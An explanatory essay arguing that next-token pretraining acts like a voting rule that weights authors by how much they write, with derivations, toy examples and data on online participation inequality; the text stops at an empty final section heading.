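# Next-token prediction as a voting rule that weights authors by how much they write

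## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece is likely to come next. Developers make one by fitting it to an enormous collection of writing by millions of people, who disagree about many things. The fitting procedure settles these disagreements without a separate step for doing so, by weighting each author roughly in proportion to how much of the text is theirs. A small minority of people write most of what is online, so the result resembles an election in which prolific writers have thousands of votes and people who write nothing have none.

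Suppose a town is debating whether to close its centre to cars. Ana is in favour and has posted nine comments, while Ben is against and has posted one. All ten comments are the same length, open with the same question and end with the writer's answer, "yes" or "no". A model trained only on these comments, and fitting them as closely as possible, will give "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the question. If it answers the question a thousand times, sampling from those probabilities each time, about nine hundred answers will be "yes", even if Ana has persuaded nobody.

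The model's 0.9 comes from token weighting, which gives authors influence in proportion to how much text they write. Equal author weighting gives each author the same total influence however much they wrote, so "yes" would get 0.5. One person, one vote also counts people who write nothing. If the town had eight more residents who agree with Ben and never post, "yes" would get 0.1 under that rule.

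The result in the toy case depends on how much Ana wrote on this question, so another million words from her about baking would not change the 0.9. Unlike the toy, a real model generalises from text on neighbouring subjects and never fits its training text perfectly, so the claim needs the word "roughly".

### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, either a word or part of a word. In next-token prediction, the model takes the tokens so far and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These probabilities depend heavily on context. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar, where a model that uses only the last few words has no information about the setting and might continue with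 "three course menu". The paper describes one way to model this, in which each document has its own hidden context that shifts the odds on its words. An author's habits and opinions can be part of that context, so a prompt in Ben's style may draw more of Ben's answers than his share of the text would suggest.

During training, developers run real text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) states the goal as maximum likelihood: find the parameters that make the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the training text add up to as much as possible. For a text of $M$ tokens in all, the quantity to maximise is

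$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid c_k)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_k$ for the $k$-th token, and $c_k$ for everything before it in the same sequence. The sum has one term for each token of the training text and no variable for the author. An author with a thousand tokens therefore contributes a thousand terms, which is the source of the weighting by volume.

The corpus is all the text a model is trained on. In a doctoral thesis, *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models*, Gururangan (2024) tabulated the sources used to train fifteen models from around 2020 and found the same few repeatedly: Wikipedia, books, news and filtered copies of the web. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia, books, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a filtered part of Common Crawl, a service that copies web pages in bulk. A single monthly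 snapshot from Common Crawl holds almost a terabyte of text. Little of this text comes with information about its authors, so nobody, including the developers, has a list of who wrote the corpus and how many words each person contributed.

Training on the corpus is called pretraining, and it is the first and largest stage. The resulting model is called a base model. A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions if the text looks like the start of a questionnaire.

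Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers continue the training on examples of requests with good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes them. First, people say which of two outputs they prefer, for many pairs. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In a variant, people write a list of principles and a language model compares the outputs. Either way, a second group of people, the raters or the drafters of the principles, influences the answers. The claim about volume is primarily about base models, and experiments are needed to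 determine how much of the weighting survives post-training.

### Voting rules, and how training matches one

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the preferences of a number of people into a collective result. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the standard form: a set of voters, a set of alternatives, a preference order for each voter, and a function that picks a winning alternative for every possible combination of those orders. The choice of function can change the winner even when the ballots are the same, as Conitzer and colleagues show in an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, puts C first. Instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, elects B.

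Two extensions of the standard form bring it closer to language models. Voters can have unequal weights, as shareholders do at a company meeting, and a rule can return probabilities instead of a winner. Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature on rules that return probabilities, and note that developers already configure language models to respond with some randomness. The simplest probabilistic rule picks one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. With the 23 voters, it would select A, B and C with probabilities 8/23, 9/23 and 6/23.

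A base model that samples its answers works much like the hat. In the town, the hat holds nine slips from Ana and one from Ben. Developers can also have the model always output the most likely token, a setting that *Looking beyond the next token* calls "greedy". The model then gives Ana's answer in every run, as in plurality voting, where the alternative with the most ballots wins.

| Part of a vote | Counterpart in training | Where the match is loose |
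|---|---|---|
| Voters | The people whose writing is in the corpus | Few documents identify their author, and some have none or several |
| Ballots | Passages that bear on the question | Authors wrote them for other purposes |
| Weight of a voter | The number of tokens the author contributed on the question | Developers change it when they filter, copy or resample text |
| Alternatives | The possible continuations of a prompt | Nobody drew up a list of candidates |
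| Way to pick the outcome | The fitted probabilities, plus the setting that turns them into text | Post-training intervenes between the two |
| Outcome | The generated answer | It differs from prompt to prompt and from run to run |
| Abstention | Publishing nothing | Most people who abstain do not know that there is a vote |

The comparison to voting is weakest on consent. People who reviewed a toaster in 2011 did not agree to take part in a collective decision, and could not have known that one was coming. A few writers now do take part on purpose. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen has begun to think of himself as writing for AI, partly to increase his influence on the world. He is voting in something like the ordinary sense. The article adds that anyone who posts publicly is writing for the models too, whether or not they mean to,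 and the toaster reviewers had this unintended kind of influence.

A ballot records the choice of the person who casts it, but a passage of text may express views its author rejects. A historian may quote a slogan to condemn it, a novelist may write lines for a bigot, and a reporter may summarise both sides of a lawsuit. The training objective treats those tokens like any others. A model that uses context well will learn that the slogan belongs inside quotation marks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even sincere writing is an uncertain guide to what its author wants. The Stanford chapter calls the general difficulty the inversion problem. Behaviour does not reveal preference when habit, fatigue, setting or strategy also drive it. The chapter's example is a pantry that records someone eating Doritos and infers a preference for them, though the person would rather eat something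 healthier and gives in when the packet is there. Similarly, forty furious comments posted in one night may reflect the writer's circumstances that night more than how much the issue matters to them.

Much of the corpus consists of factual claims rather than opinions, such as the boiling point of water, the syntax of a programming language or the result of a football match. It would be odd to say that authors vote on these, though one branch of voting theory comes close to saying so. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012) treats ballots as noisy evidence of a correct outcome and examines which familiar rules return the outcome that makes the observed ballots most probable. Next-token training also maximises a likelihood, but it estimates the distribution of the text itself, errors included, rather than a correct outcome behind it.

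Weighting by volume also has a weakness on questions of fact. If votes are evidence, many votes are worth more than one only to the extent that they are independent. Ana's nine comments repeat one person's judgement, so a rule that counts them as nine independent observations will be overconfident. Whether text should count as a vote is a separate and harder question.

### Who has come near the claim

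The closest statement of this claim comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2024 that by writing, "you are voting on the future of the Shoggoth". The shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction and a nickname for large language models. In Branwen's account, people vote with tokens that the model has to predict, and those who do not write give up their say in the outcome. He also says that values nobody has put into text might as well not exist for the model. His annotated transcript, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, summarizes writing as a way to influence future models. He offers these ideas as advice to writers and does not say how much weight an author gets or what a different rule would do.

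Capital Gains' newsletter essay *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right* applies a similar idea to politics. It argues that progressive politics takes more words than conservative politics, because people who want a change have to describe it and argue for it, while people content with the way things are can point to what already exists. Progressives would then have a larger share of the training text than of the population. This is a commentator's conjecture, not backed by a count of tokens. The essay also says that opponents of gay marriage began writing about it only after its advocates had, and that they adopted the advocates' framing. If so, that complicates the argument, because some of the text written by one side used the other side's terms.

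Gururangan argues that existing corpora implicitly favour the text of the most powerful authors in society, and that people whose writing is less likely to be in the corpus are less likely to influence the model. He adds that ordinary training can emphasise parts of the data in proportion to how easy they are to obtain, which is close to saying that authors are weighted by how much of their text is available. But he measures advantage by social position (wealth, education, sex, race and region), which overlaps with volume of writing but is not the same. A retired engineer with 60,000 forum posts has a great deal of weight by volume but may have almost no social power.

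The view that takes up the most text is also not necessarily the view most people hold, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. The legal scholars Hacohen and Elkin-Koren write that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) have greatly expanded the ability to identify "majoritarian social trends" in data. This is true if the majority is counted by text rather than by people. In the town of ten, nine out of ten comments support the closure even though nine of the ten residents oppose it.

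Researchers have developed the comparison with voting most fully for post-training, where it is easier to make because raters do state preferences between alternatives. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) defines a "preference modeling voting rule" as a function that gives any piece of text a score representing a population's assessment of it. An and Du's February 2026 survey, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, goes further and describes loss functions, the quantities that training minimises, as implicit aggregation rules. One of its headings includes the phrase "the hidden ballot in the loss function". The ballots here are raters' comparisons of outputs, though the phrase would also fit pretraining very well. An and Du report a proof that the standard way of fitting a reward model to people who disagree amounts to a Borda count. Their table of machine-learning systems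 that contain a hidden voting rule lists auction design, models that learn to rank or elect, and preference-based alignment, but not pretraining.

The same survey does describe a mechanism that nearly matches the claim. Duetting and colleagues proposed in 2024 that several advertisers, each with its own language model, could write a joint advertisement by bidding for influence over every next token. One version of their rule averages the models' next-token probabilities, weighting each model by its advertiser's bid. The claim ascribes the same formula to pretraining, with authors in place of the advertisers' models and the amount each author has written in place of the bids.

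## How the training loss turns amount of text into weight

The designers of the advertising mechanism chose to average the models' probabilities. In pretraining, nobody chooses this, but the same kind of average follows from the training loss in a few lines of algebra if the model can fit every context exactly.

### From a sum over tokens to an average over authors

Let $x$ now stand for a context, meaning all the text before some position in the corpus, and $y$ for the next token. Maximising the likelihood of a corpus of $M$ tokens is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability per token.

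The same context can occur many times with different tokens after it. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which may be followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". He therefore rewrites the loss as a sum over distinct contexts, each with its own table of next-token frequencies. Those frequencies can be split by author.

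Suppose author $i$ wrote $n_i$ tokens in all. Let $q_i(x)$ be the share of those tokens that come directly after context $x$, and let $p_i(y \mid x)$ be the fraction of times that the author, having reached $x$, continued with $y$. Author $i$ then wrote $y$ after $x$ exactly $n_i\,q_i(x)\,p_i(y \mid x)$ times, and the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_x \sum_y \Big[\sum_i n_i\, q_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x)\Big] \log p(y \mid x)$$

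The bracket holds a count, the number of times anyone wrote $y$ after $x$. Dividing it by $C(x) = \sum_j n_j q_j(x)$, the number of times the context occurs at all, gives a probability distribution:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{n_i\, q_i(x)}{\sum_j n_j\, q_j(x)}$$

This is a linear pool, a weighted average of several people's probability distributions. To see that it minimises the loss, rewrite the loss once more:

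$$\text{loss} = \sum_x \frac{C(x)}{M}\Big[H\big(\bar p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$H$, the entropy of the text, measures the variety in what people write after $x$, and no model can reduce it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss therefore reaches its minimum when $p = \bar p$ in every context. This assumes an unrestricted model, one that can set its probabilities for each context independently.

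In the town of Ana and Ben, the weights after the question are 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. Ana always continues with "yes", and the pooled probability of "yes" is 0.9. The average loss on the answers (in natural logarithms) is 0.69 for a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.47 at 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 slightly lowers the loss on each of Ana's nine comments, but it makes Ben's one comment so improbable that the average loss rises.

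The weight $w_i(x)$ is also the posterior probability that author $i$ wrote a token picked at random from the corpus, given only the text before it. The prior is $n_i/M$ and the likelihood is $q_i(x)$. If the text before the question includes Ben's signature, Ben's weight goes to 1 and Ana's goes to 0, despite her nine comments.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derive an unweighted average in a simpler setting. They study models that learn chess from many players' games. Their theory assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and $k$ experts who all face the same positions and are equally likely to supply the move. The cross-entropy minimiser is then the plain mean of the experts' distributions. They note that dropping the assumption of equally likely experts could introduce a Bayesian weighting, which they leave to future work. That assumption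 fails badly in a text corpus, and $w_i(x)$ is a weighting of this kind.

### What gives an author weight

The product $n_i q_i(x)$ is the number of times author $i$ reached context $x$, so an author's weight is specific to a topic. Ana's words about baking don't change her weight on the traffic question, because they raise her $n$ and lower her $q(x)$ there by the same factor.

*Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) addresses a closely related problem, how to combine predictors trained on different sources. For example, a developer might have separate sentiment predictors for reviews of televisions, laptops and CD players, and want one predictor for electronics in general. The paper shows that no fixed weighted average of the predictors does well, even in very simple cases. Its solution weights each predictor, at each input, by a constant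 for its source times the probability of that input under the source (plus a small smoothing term), which has the same form as $w_i(x)$. Hoffman and colleagues look for constants that make the combined predictor about equally accurate on every source, whereas in pretraining the constant is the author's share of the corpus, regardless of how that affects accuracy on anyone's text.

The length of a text matters less than how often its author answers the question. Suppose Ben expands his comment into a 3,000-word essay on the history of the town's streets, which ends with the same question and the same "no". If the model's context is only the question, as in the toy example, Ben has still answered it once and Ana nine times. The rest of his essay affects what the model writes about the history of streets.

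An author's weight on a question depends on how often they express a view on it in writing. Total length is a good approximation only if authors express their views at similar rates. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, mention a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people who write about a yellow banana seldom mention its colour. Similarly, people may rarely write down a view that everyone in their circle takes for granted, however much they write.

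A view can also be worded in many ways, such as "yes", "close it" or "the cars have to go". Wagner and Abend define the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. The probability of a view is the same kind of sum, so an author contributes to it whenever they express the view, whatever words they use.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

A weighted average of probabilities is not the only way to merge several people's distributions. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which multiplies them. With fixed weights $\beta_i$ that add up to one,

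$$p_{\text{lin}}(y) = \sum_i \beta_i\, p_i(y), \qquad p_{\log}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(y)^{\beta_i}$$

where $Z$ rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the logarithmic pool as an ordinary average taken on the scale of log-odds. His example has two forecasters who give sunshine, cloud and rain probabilities of (60%, 36%, 4%) and (75%, 5%, 20%). With equal weights the logarithmic pool is (75%, 15%, 10%), while the linear pool would be (67.5%, 20.5%, 12%).

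The two pools differ sharply when people rule things out. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and each splits nearly all of the probability between the two beds they did not check. A linear pool gives the third bed just under 50%, and a logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear pool to a logical "OR" and the logarithmic pool to an "AND". Under the logarithmic pool, an outcome gets zero probability if any member gives it zero.

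Which pool comes out of training depends on the order of the two arguments in the KL divergence. Abbas set out both cases in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give short proofs:

- The linear pool minimises $\sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p)$, with the authors first and the model second.
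- The logarithmic pool minimises $\sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_i)$, with the model first.

This section avoids the names "forward" and "reverse" because Razafindralambo and colleagues call the authors-first version forward, while Lee and colleagues call it reverse. The order matters because KL is not symmetric. It would not matter for a symmetric measure such as the squared error behind the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that such symmetric measures lead to the linear pool.

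In next-token training, the corpus supplies the tokens and the model assigns them probabilities, so for each author $i$ the loss contains $-\sum_y p_i(y)\log p(y)$, where $p_i$ is the author's next-token distribution and $p$ is the model's. This term equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p)$ plus a constant, with the author's distribution as the first argument. It goes to infinity if the model gives zero probability to something the author wrote. The model must therefore give some probability to every author's words, and no author can rule out words that another author uses.

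The logarithmic pool is undefined for the town because Ana and Ben each give the other's answer zero probability. If each instead had a 1% chance of writing the other's answer, then with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the linear pool would give "yes" a probability of 89.2% and the logarithmic pool would give it 97.5%. "No" would therefore get 10.8% under the linear pool, close to Ben's 10% share of the text, but only 2.5% under the logarithmic pool.

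Razafindralambo and colleagues call a linear pool with equal weights "highly democratic" because each member's distribution stays visible in the result. The description fits less well when one member holds nine tenths of the weight. Researchers who study pooling usually justify the weights they use. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, report that weights are sometimes based on experts' past performance, and propose weights that depend on how close the experts' opinions are to one another. In their example, three experts give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2. Equal weights give 0.383, and their method gives 0.318 because the first expert's opinion is far from the other two and so gets less weight. The weights in pretraining depend on neither accuracy nor agreement.

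Lee and colleagues similarly treat each author as an agent with a distribution over tokens, but they build their theory on the logarithmic pool. They object that a linear pool amounts to drawing one ballot at random, which they call a random dictatorship. They prove that if a member's welfare is the average log-probability the member gives to the pool's outcomes, a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off. A logarithmic pool can, but only with three or more possible outcomes. On a yes-or-no question like the town's, two people who disagree cannot both gain under either rule. Lee and colleagues study the components inside a single network. The network adds the components' scores before converting them into probabilities, which amounts to logarithmic pooling. A network can combine its components this way and still output a linear pool of authors, because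 the loss determines which output is best but not how the network computes it.

Neither pool adds up evidence from independent sources. Neyman gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every value is equally likely. Two people each see one flip come up heads, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, and both pools return 2/3. That is right if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the answer should be 3/4. Both pools would still return 2/3 for a thousand independent witnesses who each gave a probability of 2/3.

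### Splitting an account, and other ways to average

Ana might open three accounts and post three comments from each. The pool does not change, because $3 + 3 + 3 = 9$. In general, if author $i$ writes under several names $a$, the counts add up:

$$\sum_a n_a\, q_a(x)\, p_a(y \mid x) = n_i\, q_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x)$$

Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for both pools, in which a member splits into identical copies and divides their weight among them. With counts of text, the copies don't have to be identical. One of Ana's accounts could argue for closing the town centre and another against, and the total would still match what Ana wrote. The result also means that the weights apply even if nobody identifies the authors.

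Under token weighting, people can't gain influence by dividing their text among several accounts, though they can by writing more. Equal author weighting is vulnerable to such splitting. If it counted Ana's three accounts as three authors, the weight on "yes" would rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

A developer could average the loss within each document first, or within each author's collected writing, instead of averaging it over all tokens. Every document, or every author, would then have the same total weight. For example, an essayist might write one piece of 10,000 tokens that reaches the disputed question ten times, while a commenter writes ten comments of 100 tokens that each reach it once. If their answers are equally long, averaging over tokens gives the two writers equal weight on that question. Averaging within documents first gives the commenter 100 times the essayist's weight, and averaging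 within authors first gives the commenter 10 times as much.

| The loss averages over | Factor on each token | Essayist's count after the factor | Commenter's count after the factor | Essayist's weight at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Documents | 1 / length of the document | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Authors | 1 / author's total tokens | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |

Averaging by document favours people who write many short things. Averaging by author gives both authors the same total influence, but the essayist spreads it over more subjects. Suppose Ana has written a million tokens, mostly about baking, and Ben has written one comment of 100 tokens. Author averaging gives each of her nine answers a weight of one millionth and his one answer a weight of one hundredth, so the probability of "Yes", her answer, falls below 0.1%. The 0.5 in the original example holds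 only if both of them write about nothing else, or if a developer equalises authors separately for each question.

Thrampoulidis writes the pretraining loss as a sum over the positions in sequences of equal length, which makes it an average over tokens. Wagner and Abend write the instruction-tuning loss as an average over the tokens of each response, so a long response counts no more than a short one. The weighting formula can therefore change between training stages.

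### When volume changes the result

A larger example shows how much the results of different ways of counting can differ. In a hypothetical online community of 1,000 people, everyone holds either view A or view B on some question. Most members write nothing and a few write most of the content, a pattern called participation inequality.

| Group | People | Tokens each | Hold view A | Tokens in total |
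|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 900 | 0 | 540 (60%) | 0 |
| Occasional | 90 | 1,000 | 45 (50%) | 90,000 |
| Prolific | 10 | 81,000 | 2 (20%) | 810,000 |

Counting people, 587 of 1,000 hold view A, which is 58.7%. Among the 100 authors the figure is 47%.

Getting from tokens to views requires assuming that all writers express their own views at the same constant rate per token and in contexts that look alike. If that rate is once per 1,000 tokens, the text contains 900 statements of a view. Occasional writers who hold view A contribute 45 of these, and the two prolific writers who hold it contribute 162. Together they make 207 statements, or 23%, which is also their share of the tokens. An unrestricted model trained on this text would give view A a probability of 0.23, even though most of the community holds it.

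The gap between the author share and the token share has an exact formula. Let $p_i$ be the share of author $i$'s statements that favour view A (here 1 or 0), and let a bar denote the average over all authors. The token-weighted share is the average of $n_i p_i$ divided by the average of $n_i$. Since covariance is defined by $\mathrm{Cov}(n,p) = \overline{np} - \bar n\,\bar p$,

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\, p_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{\overline{np}}{\bar n} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n,p)}{\bar n}$$

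In the community, $\bar n$ is 9,000 tokens, $\bar p$ is 0.47 and $\overline{np}$ is 2,070. The covariance is $2{,}070 - 4{,}230 = -2{,}160$. Dividing it by 9,000 gives $-0.24$, so the identity gives $0.47 - 0.24 = 0.23$.

Weighting people by how much they write distorts the result only if their volume of writing correlates with their opinions. If five of the ten prolific writers held view A instead of two, view A would get 50% both by author and by token, even though ten people would still write 90% of the text. If eight of the ten held it, view A would get 77% by token. We can't tell which side gains, or whether either does, just from knowing how concentrated writing is.

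Rather little correlation is enough, though. Covariance is the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, so the distortion equals

$$\rho \times \sigma_p \times \frac{\sigma_n}{\bar n}$$

The last factor measures how unequal the amounts of writing are relative to their mean. It is 2.67 here, and $\sigma_p$ is about 0.5. A survey researcher would call the correlation of $-0.18$ between volume and view A weak, but it moves the result by 24 percentage points. If the amounts of writing were more unequal, an even weaker correlation could move the result as much.

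Chance alone can create a link between how much authors write and which view they hold. Suppose each of the 100 authors picks a view by tossing a fair coin, regardless of how much they write. If they all wrote the same amount, view A's share of the text would typically land about 5 points from 50%. With the community's actual amounts, the typical deviation is 14 points, because the result depends so heavily on the tosses of ten authors.

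The identity also applies when people who write nothing are included, with $n_i = 0$. The average over all 1,000 members is then 58.7%, from which 35.7 points are subtracted. Of those, 11.7 points come from who writes at all and 24 from how much the writers write.

If the rate isn't constant, the number of statements replaces $n_i$ and the algebra stays the same. Suppose the prolific writers mostly discuss other things and state their view only once per 10,000 tokens. Each then contributes about 8 statements instead of 81, and view A gets 36%. If every author states a view exactly once, view A gets 47%, the same as its share of authors, even though the amounts of text are just as unequal.

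### What the ideal derivation leaves out

Real models cannot set each context's probabilities independently, because all contexts share the same parameters. The softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, also gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so a model with finite parameters can only approach a frequency of zero. Thrampoulidis works out when the loss can get arbitrarily close to its minimum in a simplified model where only the last layer learns. The shared parameters must be able to reproduce the right odds among the tokens that occur after each context and push the probabilities of all other tokens toward zero. With too few parameters, the model cannot do this for every context at once, and some errors remain.

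Those errors will tend to be in rare contexts, because the loss weights each context by $C(x)/M$. An error in a context that occurs a million times adds a million times as much to the loss as an equal error in one that occurs once, so a model with limited capacity achieves a lower loss by being accurate where there is a lot of text. The amount of text therefore influences which contexts the model fits well, in addition to weighting authors within each context.

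*Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026) points out that most contexts occur only once, even in a very large corpus. For such a context, the pool contains only one author. The unrestricted minimiser would give probability 1 to whatever that author wrote next, and would leave predictions undetermined for contexts that never occurred. A model that reached the minimum would have memorised its training text. Pooling across authors becomes useful only when a model treats different contexts as similar and shares statistics between them.

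Kapatsinski tested how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, does this. He made up a language of three-token strings. The first token was one of 110 new tokens, some common and some rare, the second was X or Y, and the third was A or B. For each of 50 data sets, he trained GPT-2 further on 1,000 strings, passing through them repeatedly. After the first pass, the model had learned how X and Y differ, but it treated all contexts with the same middle token alike. By the twentieth pass, it relied mostly on the statistics of each specific context. It relied more on other contexts with the same middle token when a context was rare than when it was common.

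The model's estimates were closest to the probabilities that generated the data at about the eleventh pass, while it was still borrowing. After that, they moved away from those probabilities and toward the observed frequencies. Matching the counts exactly, as the ideal derivation requires, made the estimates less accurate. The language was tiny and GPT-2 is an old, small model, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much borrowing happens in large models.

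A rough way to include sharing is to let nearby contexts count in part:

$$w_i(x) \propto \sum_{x'} K(x, x')\, n_i\, q_i(x')$$

Here $K(x,x')$ is how much the text after $x'$ affects the prediction after $x$. A trained network has no such table of similarities, so this is only a sketch of how the weights should shift. Ana's posts about parking charges would get some weight on traffic, but her baking posts would still get almost none. If another resident had written the town's only two posts about wheelchair access to the centre, the exact formula would give that resident all the weight on the subject. With sharing, part of that weight would go to Ana, even though she has never mentioned wheelchair access.

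## How unequally people write online

Token weighting and equal author weighting give different results only if some people write more than others. This is true on every platform covered here, but the measured inequality depends on the platform, the length of time studied and whether the count includes people who write nothing. Most studies count posts, comments or edits rather than words, so they only indirectly measure an author's weight in a corpus.

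### The 90-9-1 rule

Will Hill made the first detailed study of participation inequality in the early 1990s, at Bell Communications Research. The best-known account is by Jakob Nielsen, a web design specialist. His *Participation Inequality* (2006) gives a rule of thumb for online communities: 90% of users read and never contribute, 9% contribute a little, and 1% account for almost all the activity. The invented community of 1,000 people has these proportions.

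Part of his evidence came from Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web. Steve Whittaker, Hill and two colleagues studied more than two million messages. People who posted only once wrote 27% of them, and the most active 3% of posters wrote 25%. A message picked at random was about as likely to come from one of 580,000 one-time posters as from one of 19,000 frequent posters, so a frequent poster had about 30 times the weight of a one-time poster. Nielsen calls this "highly unfair" if the aim is to assess a community's feelings, and the same complaint applies to token weighting.

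The rule is approximate, and Nielsen's own examples depart from it. About 5% of internet users had a blog in 2006, but only 0.1% of users posted daily. For Wikipedia, he compares 68,000 active contributors with 32 million visitors and gives proportions of 99.8%, 0.2% and 0.003%. The visitors are from the United States alone, while the contributors could be anywhere, so the true share of contributors was smaller. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) describes the rule as "not rigorously tested".

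In 2012 the BBC published research that seemed to overturn the 1% rule, which predicts that 90% of people online are lurkers, who read without contributing. *New BBC research shows the 1% rule is history* (The Next Web, 2012) reports that a survey of 7,500 adults, representative of the British online population, found only 23% were lurkers. The other 77% were active in some way. According to GAMESbrief (2012), 17% of the sample were intense creators, 44% started easy things such as uploading photos or opening a discussion, and 16% only reacted to others.

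The two sets of figures measure different things. The BBC counted "liking" and rating as participation, but neither adds text to a corpus, and uploading a photo may add a caption at most. The journalist Bobbie Johnson, whom Netimperative quotes, also objected that the 1% rule was only a rough guide to activity within a single community and was never meant to describe the whole web.

Inequality within a site can exaggerate inequality in a corpus drawn from many sites. Suppose a hundred people read the same hundred forums, and each person posts in a different one. Every forum then has one writer and 99 lurkers, but if everyone writes the same amount, each person contributes an equal share of the combined text.

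Lurking also looks more common the more narrowly a study defines the community. Ramachandran and Chaintreau (2015), in *Who Contributes to the Knowledge Sharing Economy?*, examined links to news sites on Twitter in 2009. Of the roughly 3 million accounts that posted a link to cnn.com or followed someone who did, only 4,458 posted one. Many of the others presumably posted about other subjects.

### Measuring concentration

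The simplest measure is a top share, such as the percentage of comments that the most active 1% of authors wrote. It does not show how the text is divided within the top group or among everyone else.

The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. Take every possible pair of authors, find the average gap between the amounts they wrote, and divide it by twice the mean amount:

$$G = \frac{1}{2N^2\,\bar n}\sum_i\sum_j |n_i - n_j|$$

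Here $N$ is the number of authors, $n_i$ is the amount author $i$ wrote and $\bar n$ is the mean. $G$ is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if a single person in a large group writes everything.

The effective number of authors is the number of equally weighted authors that would give the same concentration:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2} = \frac{N}{1 + (\sigma_n/\bar n)^2}$$

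The 100 writers in the invented community count as about 12.3 writers. Survey researchers use the same formula to calculate the effective size of a weighted sample. In *Contending with the 80/20 rule when studying online behavior*, Pew Research Center describes a group of respondents whose effective size fell to 77 adults after this kind of adjustment, too few to analyse on their own.

Kim and Noh warn that two distributions can have the same Gini coefficient and quite different structures. Three ways for 100 people to divide up the writing show how large the difference can be:

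| Who writes the text | Gini coefficient | Effective number of authors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people write equal amounts and 80 write nothing | 0.80 | 20 |
| 10 people write 90% and the other 90 write 10% (the invented community's writers) | 0.80 | 12.3 |
| 1 person writes 81% and the other 99 write 19% | 0.80 | 1.5 |

Counting silent people also changes the Gini coefficient. Adding the invented community's 900 silent members raises it from 0.80 to 0.98, although the text is the same. The effective number stays at 12.3, because people who write nothing add nothing to either sum. This makes the effective number more useful for questions about training text. But it contains no information about the silent members, so it can't show how far the writers differ from the population.

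The effective number of authors, $N_{\text{eff}}$, determines how much chance can move the result. If authors choose sides by tossing a coin, the typical deviation from 50% is $0.5/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$, which gives the 14 percentage points found earlier for the invented community. With a million effective authors it would be only 0.05 points. The ratio of $N_{\text{eff}}$ to $N$ determines how strongly a link between volume and opinion distorts the result, since the factor $\sigma_n/\bar n$ in the covariance identity equals $\sqrt{N/N_{\text{eff}} - 1}$. This distortion doesn't shrink as the corpus grows, so a very large corpus can have almost no random error and still be heavily biased toward the views of prolific writers.

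### News comments, social networks and reviews

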